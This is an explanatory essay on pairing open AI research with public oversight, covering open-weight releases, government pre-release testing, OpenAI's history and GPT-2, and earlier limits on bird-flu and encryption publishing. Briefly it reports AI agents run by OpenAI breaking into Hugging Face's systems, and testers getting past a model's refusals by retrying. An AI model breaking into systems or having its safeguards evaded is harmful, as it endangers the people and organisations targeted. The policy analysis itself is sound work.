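# Pairing open AI research with public oversight of frontier development

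## What openness and public oversight mean for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build them, and outsiders can often examine them only as far as those companies allow. Since 2015, some people in the field have proposed open research and public oversight together as remedies. Open research means publishing methods, results, code or data so that anyone can check and build on them. Public oversight means supervision by a body with public authority, as distinct from a company's own policy.

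Both remedies would make developers answer to people outside the company, but they also conflict. A medicines regulator can order a drug off the shelves when harm comes to light, but nobody can recall a published method or a file that thousands of people have copied.

### What a developer can publish

The words "open" and "closed" come from software, where openness mostly meant access to source code. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that these words mislead lawmakers because an AI system has many more parts. They count eight, from computing hardware to the people who do the work, and a developer can open each one to a different degree. They also warn that treating openness as all-or-nothing makes an outright ban look like a natural policy choice.

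A research paper describes a method, so readers with enough money and hardware can repeat the work, and readers without them can still find mistakes in it. Code saves them from rebuilding the software, but it does not contain what the model learned. Training data can help explain why a model gives the answers it does, but it can also be harmful in itself. Nobel and colleagues cite an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, replicating a model typically requires almost all of these components, plus a record of how the developer put them together.

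Model weights are the numbers set during training, which is the most expensive part of the work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it again. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of new data to change its behaviour.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. "Open-source" is a stricter term for a model released under a free licence with enough material to use, study, change and share it, although laws define the term differently. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases that developers advertise as open lack the training data or the full code. Users can alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

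A developer can also keep the weights private and publish its safety methods, such as techniques for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, so that other firms can adopt or criticise them. Published test results let outsiders compare companies' claims. If the developer also releases the tests, anyone can rerun them, but other developers can then tune their models to the questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and considers it plausible that this is because open-weight models are tuned more heavily to public benchmarks.

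### What an overseer does

Oversight consists of four functions: seeing what developers are building, testing it, delaying or refusing its release, and correcting harm afterwards.

Seeing comes first, and it is hardest while a model is still in training, because nobody can yet measure what the finished model will do. The size of the training run is easier to know in advance. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is:

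training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, in practice, a model's individual weights, and tokens are the word fragments in which it reads text. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

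Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B shows how the formula works. The model has 235 billion parameters, but only the 22 billion it uses for any one token count in the formula. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing that by 6 and by 22 billion gives about 36 trillion training tokens.

Legislators in Europe and the United States have written thresholds for training compute into law, since a developer can work out the figure before training starts. But compute is only a loose guide to capability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and scores 126 on Epoch's index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took little more than a quarter of that compute and scores 148. A threshold set just below GPT-4's compute would therefore miss Kimi K2.5, even though it is the more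 capable model. Openness makes training compute easier to estimate. Epoch marks its figure for the closed GPT-5 as speculative, while it marks its figures for most recent open-weight models as likely or confident.

Pre-release testing directly measures a model's dangerous capabilities before outsiders get access. An open-weight model may offer a second chance to test, because the developer may launch it as an online service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI took this approach with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to release as weights by 27 July. Between those dates, two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability.

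UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers could run only some of their cyber evaluations because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Their assessment sets no conditions for the release.

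An authority needs a stronger legal basis, such as licensing, to delay or refuse a release. Under licensing, a developer may not begin an activity or release a model without official permission. Companies sometimes delay releases voluntarily. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

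### Why nobody can undo a release

Publishing the weights does the most damage to the fourth function, correcting harm afterwards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can respond to misuse by monitoring use, filtering requests and answers, banning users, repairing weak safeguards or withdrawing the model. These measures depend on the developer controlling access. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a private computer, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can pass copies on to others.

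Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, is still present when the weights are released, but a person who has the weights can often reverse it easily. Sometimes they don't need to reverse it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Safeguards can also fail when downstream modifiers carelessly change a model that another developer released. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning modifiers accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often missed the change. They also expect little from licence terms, which are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

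One argument for publishing weights despite all this is that it helps oversight. Outsiders study a closed model through an interface that the developer controls, and the developer may change or retire the model at any time. With the weights, researchers can examine the model's internal workings and later repeat a test on exactly the same model. Some of AISI's safety research requires this access.

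Openness also lets more organizations take part. Universities and small firms that could never afford to train a large model can adapt an existing one, though CSET notes that many lack the data and computing power to do this well. Open models can also be very cheap to run, for attackers as well as legitimate users. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. AISI estimates that one would cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

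Defenders have already used open weights. Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for help when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, takes this as evidence that the systems that stop one attack can stop many more. A critic named Papadatos replies, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang does. Hugging Face is a company of AI specialists, so its experience is weak evidence about how a hospital would cope.

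### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the harm the release adds beyond what existing models, software and publications already make possible. A model that can be used for harm may add little risk if people can already do the same harm by other means.

When Moonshot announced its plans for Kimi K3, for example, GLM-5.2 was already available for download. UK AISI / CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2 on a benchmark of writing software exploits. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. On this evidence, the weights of Kimi K3 would give an attacker only the added capability over GLM-5.2. They would add no hacking ability beyond that of the strongest closed models, but they would let people use a fairly capable model without supervision.

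The answer therefore depends on the baseline, which changes over time. An authority that compares each release only with the previous one could approve many small changes that add up to a large one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged behind the leading models in general capability by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked back for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was six months when they required the open model to have a strictly higher score. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. They say the true gap may be larger, partly because leading companies do not always release their best models.

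Other measurements fall in a similar range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model on 3 December, 93 days behind. It puts Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days behind.

For hacking ability alone, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two studies used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap has widened again. The gap may still widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat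 as models may fall behind* estimates a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, citing tighter rules on chips and new obstacles to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

A lag of this length limits what a government gains by restricting a single developer. Suppose it stops one company from releasing a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. If developers elsewhere keep to their recent pace, a model of similar ability will be available for download within about half a year, without the monitoring the first company could have provided. To achieve more than a delay of some months, the restriction would also have to cover the developers who follow.

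Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, treating the dispute over restricting Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, as no longer relevant. The test results from that summer do not support this. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. A month later, Kimi K3 failed to gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. AISI also cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

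Defenders can use the months in between to find and repair weaknesses with the strongest closed models before similar abilities spread, but they still have to move quickly. In an October 2026 experiment included in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Four questions for comparing arrangements

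Laws, company policies and proposed institutions combine openness and oversight in very different ways. The same four questions make it possible to compare them.

- What stays free to publish? A rule about weights may leave papers, code and safety methods untouched, or it may cover them too.
- Who examines what, and when? A test of an open-weight model has to come before the first download if it is to influence the release.
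- What can the examiner do? Some bodies may only report what they found, while others can demand changes or refuse permission.
- What happens once the material is public? Duties may remain with the original developer or pass to downstream modifiers. If neither can contain the copies, the people exposed to misuse have to protect themselves.

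## OpenAI's promise to publish and its founders' call for regulation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that planned to publish its research. Its two co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, also wanted governments to regulate AI. Altman had argued for regulation earlier that year, and Musk was still co-chairman when he did so in July 2017, as The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) pointed out. OpenAI did not mention regulation in its launch statement, and Altman's plan for regulation included no requirement to publish research.

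### Altman's plan for an agency

Early in 2015, Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* urged the US government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, which he thought was probably decades away. He wanted the rules to slow down dangerous developers and speed up responsible ones. He thought the United States would need a new agency because its government had lost the technology industry's trust.

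The agency's first task would be to observe progress. It would look around the world for groups that were training a very capable system or already getting significant help from one. Companies working on such systems would periodically show regulators what the systems could do, but would not have to disclose how they built them.

Altman also wanted safeguards on development. Once development passed a certain checkpoint, the rules might confine work to computers with no network connection, require a person to approve each round of self-improvement, or have outsiders review parts of the code. He expected these measures to catch little beyond accidental errors. He wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible, though he accepted that they would slow it somewhat.

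Groups that complied would receive generous funding, especially for safety research. Altman also expected the law to work partly through investment, since most investors and large companies avoid breaking major laws. He wanted the first superhuman system to follow built-in rules, above all to do no harm to humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew how to write them. Finally, he called for a longer-term plan for living alongside such systems.

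One aside in the proposal fits badly with a promise to publish. Altman noted that governments had already classified privately developed knowledge that put many lives at risk, such as SILEX, a laser method for enriching uranium.

### The promise to publish

OpenAI (2015) announced on 11 December that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, though it did not require them to, and that it would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* He said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that people who adapted it would not have to share their changes.

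OpenAI's launch statement may have included a safety reservation that is no longer there. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the day after the launch, quoted OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on the site ends at "as possible". The word "safely" would have let OpenAI hold back something dangerous, but neither version gave anyone outside OpenAI a say in what counted as safe.

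### Musk's call to learn first

Musk told US state governors on 15 July 2017 that companies had to race to build AI because competitors would otherwise crush them, according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. He wanted regulators to make all of them pause, and to let them continue once convinced that it was safe. In effect he was describing licensing, which would have to cover every competitor because shareholders would not let one company slow down alone.

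KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* reported that some governors doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development. Musk answered that the government should begin by finding out where research stood. He wanted it to set up an agency to do this straight away, according to GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting*. A few weeks later he told investors that "insight is different from oversight". Korosec (2017) printed these remarks in full in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. Under his proposal, the government would first understand what was going on and then decide which rules public safety required.

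By November he was comparing AI with food, drugs, aircraft and cars, and he wrote on Twitter that "public risks require public oversight". As *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes, governments regulate those four products in very different ways, so the comparison does not specify what an AI agency would do once it had learned enough.

### Which requirements an open laboratory could meet

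A laboratory that published everything would allow more observation than Altman asked for. An agency could study its methods as well as its results, although someone would still have to test the models to find out what they could do. Outside code review would be easy because anyone could do it. Publication would also help other developers build on the work cheaply, which fits Altman's wish to slow innovation as little as possible.

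A laboratory that publishes its code and weights could not meet the requirements for containment in any lasting way. It can train a model on isolated computers and have a person approve every step, but after publication somebody else can run the same system online without those approvals. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to remove its built-in rules. Publication speeds up careless developers as much as careful ones, which defeats the purpose of Altman's plan.

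Each release also makes Musk's plan harder to carry out, because it adds to the number of groups that could compete. A regulator can order every competitor to pause only if it knows who they all are.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander responded to the launch with a parable. In the 1920s, some well-meaning people fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. If the builder makes any mistake, the bomb explodes on the workbench and destroys half the world. Sharing a technology widely protects people from a monopoly, but does not help if most users cannot handle it safely.

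Alexander then described a race between a careful developer, who will test an AI for years before switching it on, and a careless one, who wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, the careful developer can win only with a head start, which Alexander hoped would come from attracting the best researchers. If the careful team publishes its findings as it goes, the careless team can use them at once and skip the tests, so the most careless group in the world determines how fast everyone moves.

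Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human level within weeks. People would then have no time to acquire their own AIs and keep one another in check. Researchers might also learn little about the stronger system's behavior by testing the weaker one.

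He was not convinced that the dangers of a monopoly justified the risk of publishing. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and competitors had overtaken Microsoft despite the dominance of Windows. Governments can also break up monopolies and forbid abuses. If an AI could become more powerful than a government before officials noticed, the world would already be in the fast scenario, where publishing is most dangerous. This argument depends on effective public oversight, so it supports the founders' call for regulation.

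No hard takeoff has happened since. Developers have released a long series of models, and outsiders have had time to study many of them before the next one arrived. So far, this weakens the argument from speed. It doesn't weaken the argument about the race, which depends only on careless developers being able to use what careful ones publish.

### Bostrom's distinctions

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought whether openness was good depended on what a developer was open about. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners on safety.

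He was less sure about openness on capabilities. It helps society prepare and helps governments see when and where to intervene, but in some models of the race it intensifies competition. Altman wanted companies to show their capabilities only to regulators, which would give some of the benefit without informing competitors.

Bostrom judged openness about science and code beneficial in the near term because it spreads useful techniques quickly. He worried about the final stage of a race to superhuman AI, when a developer might have a working system but need six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a year's lead, the developer could wait. If its competitors had the same algorithms and code, its lead might be only a few weeks, and waiting would let someone less careful get there first. A close race also puts developers at a disadvantage if their safety measures reduce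 performance. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

Epoch AI found in early 2026 that open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, their models would match or surpass those of a leading company that stopped for six months.

In a footnote, Bostrom used a simple model to show why openness helps small groups. Suppose that building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each idea occurs to a researcher independently at a rate of *r* per year. Within *y* years, a lone researcher has any given idea with probability *p*, and a closed group of *n* researchers has it with probability *q*:

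p = 1 − e^(−ry)

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The chance of having all the ideas is p^k for the lone researcher and q^k for the group, so the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. With *ry* at 0.1, a group of ten is about 293 times as likely to succeed if three ideas are missing, and about 6.6 times as likely if everyone has published until only one is missing. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it does show that with openness, small groups that Altman's agency could ignore in a secretive field would become serious contenders.

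A laboratory could try to avoid these drawbacks by publishing in the early years and stopping later. Bostrom considered this possible, because early results would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. But he argued that one of the main reasons for openness was to prevent anyone from monopolizing the benefits of advanced AI, and that a laboratory that might stop publishing at any time could not credibly promise to share them.

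Outsiders would also struggle to check such a promise. In *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) wrote that it is difficult to verify how much a company is sharing, or to enforce either complete openness or complete secrecy. She argued for a compromise between the two and suggested that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines. She considered papers less dangerous than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone.

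### Would many AIs stop one bad actor?

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil" who used its work. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that, just as most people are good and together contain the bad ones, many AIs would probably stop an occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI so powerful that nothing could counteract it.

The reply works best where defence is about as easy as attack. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to all its users. Hugging Face did roughly what Altman had predicted when it used an open-weight model to respond to the break-in of July 2026.

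Biology may be different. Bostrom imagined an organism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. Someone would eventually release it, by accident or on purpose, and the chance rises with the number of people who have the technology, no matter how many of them are good. Altman (2026) has since acknowledged a problem of this kind, writing in *Our principles* that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen and that society needs defences that work against any pathogen.

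Altman's reply to Levy also depends on the defending AIs staying under human control. Bostrom pointed out that AIs built from the same design could all have the same flaw. Openness makes this more likely, because laboratories can reuse one another's code more easily than they can develop their own. He also doubted that competing AIs would stay in balance for long without a state strong enough to enforce the law among them. If he was right, a world of many AIs would need the regulator that Altman had asked for a few months earlier.

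### The staged release of GPT-2

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was still publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is close to the division Bostrom had recommended. OpenAI also addressed his worry about racing by committing to stop competing with another careful project, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

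GPT-2 was the first prominent test of OpenAI's promise to publish. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, with the code to run it. According to Packt Hub, a technology site, the release lacked the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

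OpenAI then published larger versions in stages:

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million parameters |
| 20 August | 774 million parameters |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion parameters (the full model) |

The delay gave researchers time to study what the model could do. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI cited a Cornell University survey in which 72% of one group found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda for their ideologies.

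By November OpenAI had a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use on its own. For example, if a website received 1,000 posts, 10 of them written by a machine, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch nine or ten of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag about 50 written by people.

When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Altman now calls the original worry misplaced, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt. The lack of known misuse supports him, but it is weaker evidence about what an immediate release would have done, because OpenAI withheld the full model for most of that year and machine-written text is hard to spot.

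Critics disagreed about whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2 and about how it had handled the decision. EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether the decision was correct, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Others accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. A former OpenAI intern discussed that accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The quality of GPT-2's text had shocked him, because in late 2016 he had been searching the output of his own models for a single plausible sentence.

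*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, argued for release because few people had made that case carefully, but did not claim that release was right. It agreed with OpenAI that judging misuse requires people from several fields and knowledge of their history. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

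OpenAI made the decision alone. Its university research partners examined GPT-2 and could advise OpenAI but not order a delay. OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media in June 2019, but no public authority had to approve the releases. OpenAI had asked governments to monitor AI's effects and track its capabilities, much as Altman and Musk had proposed.

OpenAI also could not control what other people did with the method. Hugging Face chose not to release its own large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar system. But by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The same month, two Brown University graduates published their own version of the full-sized model, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. The staged release had kept a full-sized model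 from the public for roughly six months, partly because other groups chose to cooperate.

### Why laboratories later published less

OpenAI described how GPT-2 worked even though it withheld the model. In March 2023, it withheld much of the description of GPT-4 as well. The GPT-4 technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point and that he expected safety to become more important later.

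OpenAI also had more to lose commercially than when it was founded. According to The Fletcher School, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise the money it needed to develop models. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in return for a share of future profits, and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024.

Companies once had a commercial reason to publish, even if they had no interest in the public good. Bostrom observed in 2016 that talented young researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because papers built their reputations. But publishing can also hurt a company if a paper helps a competitor copy a valuable product. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Current and former employees told the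 newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive position.

The decline goes beyond these two laboratories. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, though part of the fall may come from the index's new questions and newly added companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and how their models are used after release. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can still disclose a great deal, although IBM was not competing to build the most capable model.

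Regulation explains little of this. OpenAI did not cite regulation as a reason in 2023, more than a year before the EU AI Act entered into force. Legal risk may play a part with training data, because listing copyrighted works makes it easier for their owners to sue.

Safety and commercial motives are hard to tell apart because both lead a company to withhold methods and weights. They differ on safety research, which a company worried about harm has good reason to share even with its rivals. OpenAI still publishes some safety research. In *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, the company's researchers said they would share early ideas and smaller results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. OpenAI also returned to open weights in 2025 with its gpt-oss models. In 2023, two months after withholding the details of GPT-4, it had again called for public oversight, proposing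 an international authority for the most advanced systems.

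## The bird-flu papers and the export rules: older limits on publishing research

OpenAI decided on its own to hold back GPT-2, but governments had taken part in such decisions before. In 2011, US officials asked biologists to cut details from two papers on bird flu, and they later began to review such work before it started. Export law, which is older, requires a licence to send some technology abroad but exempts most published research.

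### The request to withhold details

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but kills many of those it infects. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each reported a laboratory strain that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* described fears that such strains could kill millions if they got loose.

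The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed the manuscripts. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Most of its members were working scientists, and the board had never before advised against publishing results. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the recommendation public on 20 December.

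Neither the board's advice nor the government's request was binding. The government also promised to arrange secure access to the missing details for people who needed them to protect public health, and to write a new policy for overseeing research that others could misuse. Both promises appear in the official statements that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012) collected.

The World Health Organization worried that the experiments could undermine an agreement from earlier in 2011, under which countries share samples of flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Some scientists objected to the secrecy. One argued in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* that plans for a nuclear weapon might help a terrorist build one, whereas Fouchier's finding enabled only more experiments. He also thought that the best of those experiments often come from unknown scientists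 with a fresh view, and that a list of approved readers would probably leave them out.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work. It lasted a year.

The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts, which clarified, among other things, that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. Officials had also struggled to set up secure access to the details, partly because export and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to share them with only some people. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

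The Dutch government also held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to a journal in the United States was an export of sensitive technology and required a licence under EU law. He applied under protest and received the licence within days. The Dutch licensing office was the only authority involved that claimed the power to stop publication. Fouchier's institution then challenged the licence requirement in court. EU export law exempts basic scientific research, but in 2013 a district court ruled that the exemption did not apply because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set the judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied.

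### Reviewing projects instead of papers

The board saw the manuscripts too late for secrecy to work well. The teams had finished their experiments, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and reviewers already had copies of the papers. The US government therefore moved the review to an earlier stage. From March 2012, federal agencies had to check the projects they funded for certain risky experiments with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. A second policy, in 2014, required research institutions to check their own projects for the same experiments and plan how to reduce the risks, including how to communicate the results.

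In October 2014 the government also stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced this pause with a review of individual projects before funding them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes a 2024 policy that combined two separately developed sets of rules, one covering research that others could easily misuse and the other covering pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it.

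President Trump changed course the day before. His executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the policy. It called for stronger independent oversight, with audits and with penalties written into funding agreements. In the meantime, it directed agencies to pause or end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that dangerously increases a pathogen's ability to cause harm or spread. On 18 June, NIH told institutions to review all their projects by 30 June and report any that met the definition, according to Elliott (2025).

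Both the old policy and the new order work mainly through public funding, so a company that pays for its own experiments can largely avoid them. Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research* notes that the order also calls for a strategy to limit and track research done without federal funding.

### How far the biology model fits AI

Frontier AI developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so the state has no grant to withhold. It would need another source of leverage, most likely chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and only a few firms make the most advanced ones.

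Reviewers can also learn less from a research plan in AI than in virology. Someone who proposes to make a virus more transmissible can state that aim in the application, and a committee can judge it. An AI developer usually sets out to build a generally more capable model and learns only afterwards how good it is at hacking or biology. An authority could still review the plan and require secure storage or a schedule of tests, but it would have to examine the finished model as well.

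The larger difference is what a reader can do after publication. Someone with the H5N1 papers still needed the virus, a suitable laboratory and considerable skill. Governments license or register many laboratories that handle such pathogens, so they can inspect those laboratories even when the papers are public. A person who downloads model weights has the working product. Large models need expensive computers, but anyone can rent those. The scientist who defended Fouchier's paper could say that it enabled only more experiments, but that defence would not apply to the weights of a model that writes working exploits.

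Limited access is easier to arrange for an AI model than it was for the H5N1 details. Officials in 2012 could not find a good way to show those details to some people and withhold them from others, whereas an AI company can give selected researchers online access to a model without handing over the weights. Some research still needs the weights, but online access gives an overseer an option between secrecy and full publication.

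### The 1985 directive on open research

In 2011, the US government could only ask the journals to cut material from the bird-flu papers, largely because of a choice it had made during the Cold War. Officials then feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that much technology had leaked, but that open scientific communication had contributed little. President Reagan accepted this distinction between open science and other sources of leaks in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

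The directive protects fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. This excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies ordinarily restrict. The products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it, and agencies should decide whether to do so before they award the grant. Agencies may not restrict how scientists report such research if it is unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

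That exception leaves room for other controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards that the directive and its covering memorandum contained a loophole. Export controls rest on a statute, so the directive could not settle how far they applied to research.

### What the export rules exclude

The Commerce Department's export regulations exclude two kinds of material from licensing. The first is published information, meaning unclassified technology or software that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. The second is fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. These exclusions matter even inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can count as an export.

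The American exclusion also covers manuscripts submitted to a journal in the hope of publication, so it avoids the problem Fouchier met in the Netherlands. But researchers lose the protection for fundamental research if they accept limits on sharing their results, as Stanford warns its staff in *Fundamental Research* (2021). A company's researchers can also qualify if they are free to publish, but the company cannot claim the exclusion for methods it keeps secret.

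Publishing something does not always exempt it from export controls. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has controlled firearm-making files posted online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, but not written explanations of how a gun works. This is the closest the export rules come to distinguishing research papers from model weights, because it separates an explanation from a file that a machine can use directly.

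### Code as speech

Encryption was the first hard case for publishing software. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. Posting one on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had designed, along with its source code. He sued when officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals court ruled that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm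 deadline and no review by a court.

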